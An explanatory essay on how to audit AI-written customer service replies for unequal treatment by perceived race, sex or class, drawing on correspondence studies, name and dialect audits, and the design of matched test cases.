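# Detecting when AI-written customer messages treat people differently by perceived identity

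## How a customer message can discriminate

Companies use language models to answer customers, settle complaints, make offers and ask for payment. A customer's message or account file may contain identity cues, such as a name, a dialect or a note, that suggest the customer's race, sex, age or class. The model may then answer an otherwise identical case differently. Researchers test for this with a method borrowed from studies of human employers and officials. They send the same request under different names and compare the replies.

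Suppose a credit card customer pays two days late, is charged a $35 late fee and writes to ask the bank to waive it. The bank's model receives this request twice, with the same wording, account history and balance, but one copy has the name Emily Walsh and the other Lakisha Washington. Here is an invented pair of replies.

| | Reply to Emily Walsh | Reply to Lakisha Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Warm, with thanks for six years as a customer | Correct but cool, with the due date and the date the payment arrived |
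| Leniency | Full credit of $35 | Credit of $20, as a one-time exception |
| Offer | A later due date, just after payday | A link to a page on budgeting |
| Pressure to pay | A mention that the balance is due on the 28th | A request to pay today, with a warning about her credit record |

Both customers got an answer and some money back, so a bank that tracks only whether its model helped would count the two cases as the same. But Washington is $15 worse off than Walsh and got a warning that Walsh did not. The four differences can also occur separately. A model could credit both women the full $35 and still press one of them harder for the rest of the balance.

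### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American discrimination law works with two ideas that are useful outside court as well. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A bank whose staff waive fees for white customers and hold Black customers to the rules is doing this. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification. Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, illustrate it with the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A power company required a high school diploma for promotion, the requirement shut out Black employees disproportionately, and the company could not show that a diploma had any bearing on the job. A bank's equivalent might be a habit of waiving fees only for people who write in formal English. (The legal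 tests have more parts than these definitions.)

Both ideas apply most easily when someone acts for a reason or adopts a practice. In the late-fee case, there may be no such person. Nobody at the bank told the model to consider race, and its instructions may never mention it. Yet the reply changes when the name changes, so the name caused the difference.

Haim and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models of the time with names typical of different groups. They treat disparities in such tests as possible disparate impact, depending on whether something justifies them, because an audit of this kind measures the effect of a name, which correlates with race, and not the effect of race itself. This is a careful reading of what the experiment identifies, but it fits the late-fee example poorly. A company accused of disparate impact can defend its neutral practice, but no bank has adopted answering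 differently by first name as a practice or would want to defend it. The best-known name audit of human employers, by contrast, presents the same sort of evidence as differential treatment by race, on the natural assumption that a recruiter who reads "Lakisha" infers something about the applicant and acts on it. A language model's replies alone cannot show whether anything comparable happens inside it.

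Human customer service already presents part of this difficulty. In *Racial bias in customer service*, Rui discusses airline staff who answer complaints on social media. According to the University of Pittsburgh's account of that research, African American customers were 12% less likely than similar white customers to get a response. Rui notes that a company is liable when its employees discriminate explicitly, but that liability is less clear when the discrimination is implicit. An investigator can at least ask an employee what they noticed and meant, but has to judge a model mainly by the pattern of its outputs.

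### How a model arrives at a reply

A model typically writes a customer reply from three pieces of text. The system prompt holds the company's standing instructions, such as to be courteous and to waive no more than one late fee a year. The customer record supplies the name, payment history and balance. The third piece is the customer's own message. Software joins the three into one text and feeds it to the model, which computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The software draws a token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of ordinary length takes a hundred or more draws.

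The text the model works from includes the customer's name along with the balance and the due date, and nothing in the procedure keeps irrelevant details from affecting the reply. If "Lakisha" even slightly changes the odds that the reply opens with "I'd be glad to" rather than "I can", it can also change the rest of the reply, because the model continues from those opening words.

The random draws also mean that the same input yields different text on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the text varies. At lower temperatures, the model picks the most likely token more often. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, studied this problem at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. One request asked for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can mean either early childhood education or electrical and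 computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes answered for one field and sometimes for the other, and the mix shifted with the name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the mix became the same for both names. Comparing a single answer for each name would therefore have shown very little about whether the name made a difference.

Testing a single pair of messages can miss a substantial gap in treatment or suggest the opposite one. Suppose the model waives the whole $35 late fee in 60 of every 100 replies to Walsh and in 50 of every 100 replies to Washington. If a tester sends one request under each name, the chance that only Walsh gets the full waiver is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The chance that only Washington gets it, which would point to a gap in the wrong direction, is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. In the remaining half of cases, both or neither get the full waiver, so the test would show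 no gap. Haim and colleagues dealt with this by running each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 responses in all.

Variation of this kind can also be harmful in itself. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite real complaints about US financial companies in the styles of people of different ages, education, social standing and places. The models were told to keep every fact, and three AI systems then chose a remedy for each version. The systems consistently favoured the styles of older, college-educated and better-off writers, but only slightly. On the complaints held back for the final test, no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. This is a profiling effect, because the difference consistently follows the identity cue. Two versions of the same complaint also got different decisions about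 money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Most of that instability looks like arbitrariness, meaning a change caused by things that should not matter, such as rewording. Arbitrariness need not favour any group, but a customer who gets the worse decision still loses money.

### Audits by letter

Researchers were comparing answers to matched letters long before language models existed. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke pioneered the method in England in 1969, according to the encyclopedia entry *Correspondence Tests*. They sent employers matched job applications, some from a John or Mary Robinson and others under names suggesting a West Indian background (Errol or Eva Gardiner) or an Indian one (Santokh Singh or Ranwi Kaur). In such tests, researchers regularly swap the letters between candidates so that a difference in writing quality isn't mistaken for a racial preference.

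The best-known study of this type, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), came a generation later. It used résumés to avoid two problems with the usual American alternative, sending pairs of actors to job interviews. Two people never match in everything an employer might notice, and actors who know the study's purpose may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the expected result. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They typically sent four résumés per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one of each pair to carry a distinctively African American name.

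Résumés with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with African American-sounding names 6.45% of the time. Applicants with white-sounding names therefore needed to send roughly 10 applications per callback, while those with African American-sounding names needed to send 15. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight additional years of experience would. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in the rest of the résumé can't explain the gap.

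A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% under white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% under African American names, a rise too small to tell from chance. A spotless payment history might likewise earn Walsh more forgiveness for the late fee than it earns Washington, and a test that used only one kind of account would miss the difference. The average gap in callbacks also came from a minority of employers. About 88% of advertisements produced equal treatment, mostly because nobody got a call, while 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% the African American ones. A model could also discriminate on average even if most individual comparisons showed no difference.

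### What a yes-or-no count misses

Bertrand and Mullainathan call their outcome measure "crude". They knew whether an employer called, but not who would have got the job or at what salary. The limitation is worse for customer messages, because the message itself is much of the service.

For *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017) emailed 19,079 American school districts, libraries, sheriffs' offices and other local bodies with simple questions, such as the opening hours or the documents a parent needs to enrol a child. Senders with white-sounding names got a reply 71.66% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 67.96% of the time. Of the replies to white-sounding names, 73.5% were cordial, compared with 67.9% of those to Black-sounding names. The replies did not differ detectably in length or response time, so measuring only those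 would have missed the difference in cordiality.

"Cordial" here meant only that the reply addressed the sender by name or contained a salutation, which software detected from words like "Dear", "Hello" and "Thank". A reply that opened politely but gave the sender no real help would still count as cordial. The comparison also covers only the offices that replied, and since fewer replied to the Black-sounding names, the two groups of offices are not quite alike.

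An audit of mortgage lenders avoids that second weakness. Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*, sent each of 5,181 loan officers two email inquiries a week apart. Overall, white-sounding clients got a reply 68.31% of the time and Black-sounding clients 65.68% of the time. Among officers who heard from one client of each race, 17.9% answered only the white client and 16.1% answered only the Black client. Most of these one-sided replies cancelled out, so people are apparently inconsistent correspondents too.

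In 1,932 cases the same officer had answered both clients, and the researchers compared the two replies with the identities masked. They had no preference in 57% of pairs, preferred the reply to the white client in 23% and preferred the reply to the Black client in 20%. They gave "more details" as a reason 47% of the time when they preferred a white client's reply, and 41% of the time when they preferred a Black client's. Outside reviewers who read the same pairs also gave this reason more often for white clients' replies, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither group found a clear difference in friendliness. The evidence for unequal content is suggestive at best and depends partly on who read the replies, a persistent problem in grading free text.

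Alexandra Feldberg and Tami Kim asked about 6,000 hotels for restaurant recommendations, writing under 12 fictitious identities. White-sounding senders received 20% more recommendations, according to the researchers' newspaper article, excerpted in Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*. The business site TriplePundit reports that hotel staff volunteered extra information in 28% of replies to white names, 16% of replies to Black names and 4% of replies to Asian names. In *Racism in Customer Service*, published in Behavioral Scientist, Feldberg and Kim observe that researchers have mostly treated discrimination as a binary outcome. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2006 audit by Shachaf and Horowitz in which librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to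 questions signed with African American or Arab-sounding names.

Tests of language models have had the same blind spot. An earlier study had models match résumés to job categories and found no bias by race or sex. Haim and colleagues suspect that its yes-or-no outcome was too coarse to show any. They instead asked models for numbers, such as a price to offer or a starting salary, partly because comparing prose requires subjective judgment. Numbers can capture the size of Washington's credit but not the warning about her credit record, which has no natural unit. The usual statistical definitions of fairness do not help much either. Statistical parity, for example, compares how often each group gets a given result, and Eloundou and colleagues point out that it applies only where there is a classification decision to compare.

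Most of the human audits relied on measuring whether people got a reply. Sheriffs' offices, loan officers and hotel clerks could discriminate by not writing back, but a bank's model will normally answer everyone within seconds. Walsh and Washington would both count as served, so any difference in how they were treated would have to be found in the text.

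## How a model learns or guesses who the customer is

In the late-fee example, the requests from Walsh and Washington differed only in the name, but real requests differ in more ways. The bank's software adds some identity cues when it assembles the prompt, and the bank can stop adding them. Other cues are in the customer's own words or voice, which the model needs in order to answer.

### What the company adds and what the customer brings

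The bank could leave the name out of the record it gives the model, have the model write to "Dear customer" and let ordinary software fill in the name afterwards. But many customers sign their messages, so the bank would have to strip names from those too.

The company has the most control over explicit attributes, such as age, income band or marketing label, when its own systems put them in the prompt. But customers also volunteer such facts. A bank customer asking for more time to pay may explain that she is retired and lives on a pension, and the bank then has a good reason to let the model use that information.

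Dialect and spelling are much harder to remove, since the wording that carries them also carries the request. A bank could have a second model put every message into standard English first, but the rewriting might make a complaint sound angrier or milder than the customer meant. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites work by Deas and colleagues showing that models routinely distort the sentiment of text in African American Language.

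Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University tested how models react to dialect alone. They adapted the matched guise, a method from the 1960s in which people rated recordings of the same phrase in different accents. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Earlier work had compared only the first two, which differ in both race and prestige, so nobody could tell which the models were reacting to. Ten models then assessed the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate.

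Abdullah and Orji measured the probability that each model gave to words like "reliable" or "irresponsible" as descriptions of the writer, and found that the models associate different dialects with different stereotypes. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah argues that ordinary testing of outputs will not catch this kind of bias. That is a good reason to examine more than the text a model writes, but a bank can't conclude from these probabilities alone that a model treats customers differently, because it might rate "irresponsible" a more likely description of a Pidgin speaker and still waive the same fees for that speaker as for other customers.

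A company also decides how much of a customer's earlier conversations to give the model. Including them spares the customer from explaining a problem twice, but it also gives the model whatever else the customer discussed. Kearney and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed earlier conversations before unrelated requests for advice. The models recommended lower salaries after conversations with non-white users, although nothing in those conversations stated the user's race.

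When a customer phones, the company can give the model a transcript or the audio. A transcript removes most of the information about pitch and accent, though transcription may be less accurate for some speakers. Newer models take in audio directly, and callers can't easily disguise their voices. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, gave eight such models 1,370 recordings, pairing men and women who said the same words in similar accents. The models had to choose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", better described the speaker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most biased model, the odds of choosing a stereotypically male profession were about 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's. When it got the same words as text, preceded by a man's or a woman's name, the odds were about 1.3 times as high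 for men's names. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias.

The evidence on accent is more mixed. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study of interviews and tests in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. *VIBE* (2026) found the largest accent differences when models gave advice, and found the same pattern in a second collection of recordings. But *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that demographic factors had relatively little effect on nine audio models, which were more sensitive to the language used and the order of the answer options. These results may be compatible, since a model could pick the same option for every accent and still write different advice.

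Any difference in the wording of replies may also be easy to miss. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), 88% of comparisons between replies to different accents were ties on respectfulness. Replies to Eastern European accents came out as least helpful, but only slightly.

### Four cues for the same customer

Most audits use one cue, often a name, and report the result as a finding about the whole demographic group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. Each prompt asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The models could answer only with yes, no or a number, and the right answer never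 depended on the user's race or gender.

The researchers signalled identity in four ways. They gave the model a line of stored memory with the user's name, reworded the question in AAVE ("I done had unexplained weight loss"), put an earlier conversation before the question, or stated outright that the user was, say, a Black male. For each question, they subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with the cue. This produced a list of shifts for each cue, one per question. If two cues affect the model in the same way, the correlation between their lists is close to 1.

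| Lists compared, for race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same group, names from different name lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, earlier conversations from two datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and stated identity | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversations and other cues | 0.7 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and white users, same cue | 0.98 |

The name lists barely overlapped, so the 0.99 suggests that an auditor can use almost any good list of names, though not that names can stand in for dialect. How a model learned that a user was Black affected the pattern of its answers more than whether the user was Black or white.

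A correlation ignores any constant gap, so the 0.98 between Black and white users does not establish equal treatment. Suppose a typically white name shifts the recommended salary on three questions by +$500, −$300 and +$100, and a typically Black name shifts it by +$400, −$400 and $0. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the recommended salary is $100 lower each time for the user with the typically Black name.

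To measure racial gaps, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users. The ratio was usually close to 1 when the cue was a name or earlier conversations. It often wasn't when the cue was dialect or stated identity, and which group did better depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, Black users did better with at least one cue and worse with another, by more than chance would explain. Gender cues also gave opposite results in eight of the nine. An audit that used only one cue would have reached a different result from most cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

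Those reversals are less dramatic than they sound. With millions of prompts, even a trivial gap is distinguishable from chance, and agreement among most of the four kinds of cue doesn't establish how a model treats people. The dialect comparison is also harder to interpret than the others, because its white version was the original question in standard English. AAVE differs from that in formality as well as in its association with race, so a white customer who writes informally might get some of the same treatment.

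Whether a model appears biased against Black customers can depend on which cue signals their identity. The broad claim that "the model is biased against Black customers" sometimes holds. In legal advice from Llama, Black users did worse under several cues, although the size of the gap varied. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users did better under some cues and worse under others, so a defensible claim would have to name the cue and the task. A bank that wants to know how its Black customers fare overall also needs to know which cues they send, because a gap that appears only with AAVE affects only customers who write to the bank in AAVE, and not all Black customers do.

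### Two other comparisons

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues across seven models and found that answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. This only seems to contradict the result above, because the paper correlated the answers themselves, not their shifts from the answer given without a cue. If a model says yes to a question under nearly any cue, that agreement raises the correlation without showing how identity affects the answers. The paper also left out dialect, the cue that diverged most in the other study.

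The two studies mostly agree on differences between groups. Weeber and colleagues looked for gaps by age, gender or race in each of eight tasks, for a total of 24 combinations. They found a significant gap in 1 of the 24 when the system prompt included a name, and in 20 of the 24 when users stated their identity in their own message. For example, users who gave an older age got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher. The researchers suggest that a model treats such a statement as a cue to tailor its answer, even when the information is irrelevant to the question.

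Real conversation histories produced gaps in 9 of the 24 combinations, and another cue reproduced exactly the same gaps in only two of those nine. An auditor who used only stated identities would therefore find a lot of bias, much of it in a situation that rarely arises. Putting a name in the system prompt produced almost no gaps, but this is weak reassurance for a bank that keeps names there, because the study used five names per group and pooled the models for its significance tests, so opposite effects in two models could have cancelled out.

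Haq and Saldías had two smaller models complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and compared the effects of stating the user's identity with those of writing in a dialect. Users described as Black got more refusals and slightly poorer answers than users described as white. When the instruction was in AAVE and stated no identity, refusals nearly disappeared and the quality gap narrowed. Only one of the two models refused, and most of its refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The prompts that stated an identity also mentioned a job, while the dialect prompts did not, so the two sets differed in more than how they signaled identity.

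*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) also found that calling someone a dialect speaker increased bias more than writing in the dialect did. Earlier research, by contrast, had found little bias when a prompt named a group openly. So neither hidden nor open cues are always more harmful, and which kind does more harm seems to depend on the group, the model and the task.

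### Inferring an identity or reacting to the words

A model might estimate the customer's race from their name and adjust its reply based on that estimate. Alternatively, the name or dialect might change the reply directly, as any other change of wording can, without the model estimating race. The customer gets the same reply either way, but stopping the model from estimating race would only help in the first case.

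One way to test whether a model infers a user's race is to ask it, as Tonneau and colleagues did with their three models, using the same prompts and allowing "unknown" as an answer. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 answered "Black" more than 99% of the time and OLMo 65% of the time. The other cues led to that answer much less often. AAVE did so 14.5% of the time with Llama and 9.7% with GPT-5.2. Names did so between 9% and 36% of the time with GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names, and earlier conversations did so less than 2% of the time with every model.

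OLMo never guessed "Black" from AAVE, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of either other model. The Black-to-white ratios for its three kinds of advice were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92. This is the clearest evidence that a model can treat dialect speakers differently without identifying them as members of any group. The prompt's reading level also helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. But where the guessed race predicted the answer, it did so more strongly than the race the researchers meant to signal, which suggests that inference also plays some part.

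A model's stated guess about a customer is imperfect evidence of what it infers. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" by default, which might be due more to training not to guess than to a lack of information. When Holtermann and colleagues asked GPT-4o Audio to guess a speaker's gender, it consistently declined because of a built-in safeguard.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something about the user from the numbers inside a model. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues trained probes on two models that had processed real conversations. The best probes scored about 70 out of 100 at telling two equally common groups apart, where guessing would score about 50. The researchers also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven user attributes directly. It did better than always naming the most common group only for gender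 and English proficiency. Models do much better when the cues are obvious, like the stereotyped ones that Neplenbroek and colleagues put into conversations for *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), but customers seldom write like that.

A high probe score may only reflect what the input text already gives away, as Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, and compared each with what could be predicted from the text alone. Some of their claims held up, while the text largely explained others. If a probe does no better than a prediction from the customer's wording, its score doesn't show whether the model has inferred who the customer is.

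*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) concludes that tests of behaviour underestimate the demographic associations inside models. However, its prompts stated the user's identity, so models may still be poor at inferring identity from real conversations.

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features behind stereotyped links between names and professions. Switching those features off in Gemma 2 9B reduced stereotyping by race and gender, but the model recognised the demographics of names as well as before. A model can therefore recognise demographics without this kind of bias, whereas OLMo's answers changed without any sign of recognition.

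The results for voice suggest the opposite. Holtermann and colleagues found that models that were better at detecting a speaker's gender also stereotyped more. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected gender 99% of the time and was the most biased, while models that detected it at close to chance showed almost no bias. This is consistent with models first identifying the speaker's gender and then applying a stereotype. But the study compared only seven models, and more capable models may both detect gender better and absorb more stereotypes. Inferring the customer's identity seems likely to contribute to the effect for voices and stated identities, and to contribute less for names. For dialect and earlier conversations, most of the effect probably comes from the text itself.

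Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topics of earlier conversations explained much of how models responded to them. The models recommended higher salaries after chats about luxury travel and lower ones after chats about budgets or job hunting. When two users had discussed different topics, Gemma's recommendations to them differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they didn't. However, younger users talked more about job hunting, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Accounting for topic reduced the influence of demographic features by a median of about 14%, so topic was only part of the explanation.

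A bank's model could similarly offer less to a customer who had once asked for help with a budget, without estimating that customer's age or race. Telling the model to disregard who the customer is might not prevent this. Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed models not to base their advice on any user characteristics, but the instruction worked only for political questions.

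## Building a test in which only the customer's identity changes

A paired test, such as sending the bank's model the late-fee request once as Emily Walsh and once as Lakisha Washington, is harder to build than it sounds. The two names differ in more than race, changing the dialect can change the facts stated in the request, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

### Choosing the cases

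The best test cases are close calls. If the bank instructs the model to waive every customer's first late fee, the model will probably waive it for both Walsh and Washington, and the test will miss a bias that would appear with a second late payment. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models make hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. It used 48 invented cases, 20 written so that either decision would be defensible and the rest written as clear approvals or refusals.

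The shared text must not hint at who the customer is. Morla and colleagues kept pronouns, ages, places and any revealing schools or employers out of their cases. They also had the cases reviewed by one practitioner in each field who didn't know the study was about fairness. The lending expert gave the loan cases 4.33 out of 5 for realism but only 2.92 for containing enough information to decide. A late-fee request without a payment history would also lack needed information, and any difference in treatment it revealed might disappear once the model was given the full account.

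### Choosing the names

To isolate race, a tester needs names that people reliably associate with one race but otherwise see as similar. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 44,000 judgments of 600 full names by 4,026 people in the United States. On average, people recognised the intended race of 85% of names from their own group and 71% of names from other groups. They also assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and income than people with white names, and they were about 20 percentage points less likely to assume that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about class, using five surveys.

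Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington are both among the 30 names in AgentFairBench. Morla and colleagues had ten volunteers rate those names. The volunteers assigned a lower social status in 56% of ratings of Black names and in none of the ratings of white names. They also assumed that people with Hispanic names were foreign-born 95% of the time. Language models varied more, with one assigning a lower status to 93% of the Black names and another to none. If a model offers Washington a smaller credit than Walsh, it may be responding to her race, her presumed income or both.

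*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), a test of how models distribute charitable aid, addresses part of this problem. Lukk started with a database from *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023), which records the race and personal traits that people associate with common American names. It includes 533 pairs of first name and surname that people rated as whole names, 124 of which have complete ratings for race, gender, competence and how hardworking the person seemed. Lukk kept 84 names after dropping those that people didn't clearly associate with one race and those whose surname suggested a different race from the whole name.

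On a five-point scale, those 84 names averaged 3.26 for competence and 3.32 for hard work. Lukk scored each name by adding its distances from the two averages. A name rated 3.4 for competence and 3.1 for hard work, for example, would score 0.14 + 0.22 = 0.36. Lukk then kept the five names closest to the averages in each combination of race and gender, for a final list of 40. Average competence ratings across the four racial groups then ranged only from 3.20 to 3.33, so a gap between groups is unlikely to be a reaction to perceived competence.

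Lukk did not match the names on income or citizenship, however. Matching also changes what the test measures. Some of the bank's customers are called Lakisha, and if the model treats them worse because it associates the name with poverty, they are still worse off. A bank could use matched names to isolate the effect of race, and a second set drawn from its actual customers to measure how the model treats those customers.

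A name's other associations can also distort the comparison. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested leaned towards names associated with women, older people and white people, and towards popular names, while the number of tokens in a name made no difference. A tester should therefore avoid comparing an old-fashioned white name with a fashionable Black one.

Using several names per group keeps one unusual name from determining the result. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how models assess start-up founders, used only three names for each combination of gender and origin. ChatGPT generated the names, and nobody checked how people perceived them. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses. It also helps to ask the audited model what each name suggests, as the résumé study *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) did, because equal treatment might otherwise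 mean only that the model missed the cue.

### Crossing, repeating and blinding

Every name should appear on every case. With 12 versions of the late-fee request, 20 names and 25 replies to each combination, the tester would collect 6,000 replies. Giving each case only some of the names would save money, but it can create a misleading gap between groups. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports an example from a side experiment on the wording of instructions, where the schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker job applications. Under one new wording, applicants with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with white names 3.43, which looked like serious discrimination. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the gap almost disappeared.

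Some of the repeats should use an identical prompt. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) compared how often each model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same with how often it did so when the patient's identity changed. Where possible, they also gave both prompts in a pair the same seed, a number that controls the randomness in a model's output.

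Whoever scores the replies should not know which customer received which. The tester can replace "Dear Lakisha" with "Dear customer", shuffle the replies and withhold the original messages. The same precautions are necessary with an LLM judge. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on pairs of short biographies that differed only in the name, and found that the models' labels reflected racial stereotypes. A judge that sees the customer's name could therefore create the gap that the tester is looking for. Dialect is harder to hide, because a reply may echo the customer's own phrasing.

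### Rewriting the request in another dialect

A matched guise test needs the late-fee request in two dialects, such as standard English and AAVE, with the same facts in both. Native speakers would write the best versions, but *DialectLLM* (2026) notes that hiring them for a large test is too expensive. Most researchers use software instead.

*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) recommends tools built on linguistic evidence, such as Multi-VALUE. Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules from an atlas of 235 features found in varieties of English, using common features more often than rare ones. One AAVE rule drops the verb "to be", so "This is my first late payment" becomes "This my first late payment". Speakers of several of the dialects checked that the tool's output was grammatical.

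The rules change grammar much more than vocabulary, and they work better for some dialects than for others. When Harvey and colleagues converted shopping questions for an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, many of the Chicano English versions came out identical to the originals. Some of the Appalachian versions had so many changes that the researchers thought the meaning had shifted and generated new ones. Tests that use rule-made dialect may also understate differences in how models treat customers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a study in which rule-made dialect hurt models' performance on reasoning problems considerably less than human-written AAVE did.

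A small grammatical change can also alter the facts. In AAVE, "I be late" means the speaker is often late. If a tool rewrote "I'm late" that way, the message would describe a habit instead of one missed due date, and the bank might have a legitimate reason to refuse the waiver.

Language models can rewrite vocabulary and tone as well as grammar, but they introduce errors of their own. Harvey and colleagues advise against using them because earlier studies found that they exaggerate dialects and imitate them as an outsider would. By contrast, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its three models used too few AAVE features, although they still stereotyped the speakers. They also made the text more positive than human writing, and a more cheerful complaint might get a kinder reply for that reason alone. DialectLLM still uses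 models, but has them apply dialect features that native linguists have validated.

Priest had models rewrite complaints in 36 styles and tested whether the facts survived. Two other models compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%, but both flagged the same rewrite in only 1.8% of cases. Both caught nearly all the factual errors Priest planted as a check, so they probably disagreed mainly about subtle cases. A simple comparison of numbers found different dollar amounts in 0.3% of rewrites and different years in 1.0%. Leaving out the suspect rewrites barely changed the gaps between styles, so altered facts probably don't explain those gaps.

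Rewriting a complaint had a bigger effect than changing its style. Priest measured how far one system's remedy probabilities moved between two versions of a complaint, on a scale from 0 to 1. They moved by 0.091 when two models had rewritten the complaint in the same style and by 0.092 when the styles differed. A tester who compares an original request with a single AAVE rewrite would therefore mostly measure the effects of paraphrasing. It's better to compare several AAVE rewrites with several rewrites in the original style.

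### The paired tweets behind earlier audits

An influential dialect audit by Hofmann and colleagues compared AAVE tweets with standard English versions written by crowdworkers, and found that models linked the AAVE tweets to negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and criminality. Harvey and colleagues examined these pairs and argue that researchers should not use them for such tests, because the two texts in a pair differ in more than dialect.

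Some of the differences came from the crowdworkers' instructions to expand abbreviations, correct punctuation and remove emoticons. These changes make any text more formal. The crowdworkers also added formality on their own. For example, one tweet ends by telling someone to "swerve", which became "I would request you that you stop" in the standard version. They were supposed to keep swear words other than the n-word, but Harvey and colleagues searched for common ones and found more in the AAVE tweet than in its standard version in over 10% of pairs.

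Models tend to respond to offensive text with offensive text, so the swearing alone could account for some of the harsher judgments. Harvey and colleagues did not measure how much, which leaves the size of the dialect effect in the tweet study uncertain. The general finding doesn't depend on these tweets alone, since Abdullah and Orji also found dialect stereotypes using their own sentences.

One remedy is to make the standard version equally informal. In their Rufus audit, Harvey and colleagues wrote every question in all the dialects, including standard English, then removed the capital letters, then the punctuation, and then added typos. A bank could do the same with the late-fee request to separate the effect of dialect from the effect of careless typing. Harvey and colleagues warn that even then, a test with machine-generated dialect is evidence of bias against text written in AAVE,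 which is a narrower claim than bias against Black customers.

### Checking that the test can find a difference

If the replies to Walsh and Washington look the same, the model may be treating them equally, or the test may be too weak to detect a difference. A positive control helps distinguish these possibilities. The tester might change the facts so that the bank's own website failure caused the late payment. If the model doesn't waive the fee more often after this change, its replies depend too little on the content of the request for the name comparison to mean much.

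Priest used controls of this kind. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. The difference between these two edits was 49 to 387 times, depending on the system, the biggest gap between writing styles, so the small style gaps were not due to general insensitivity.

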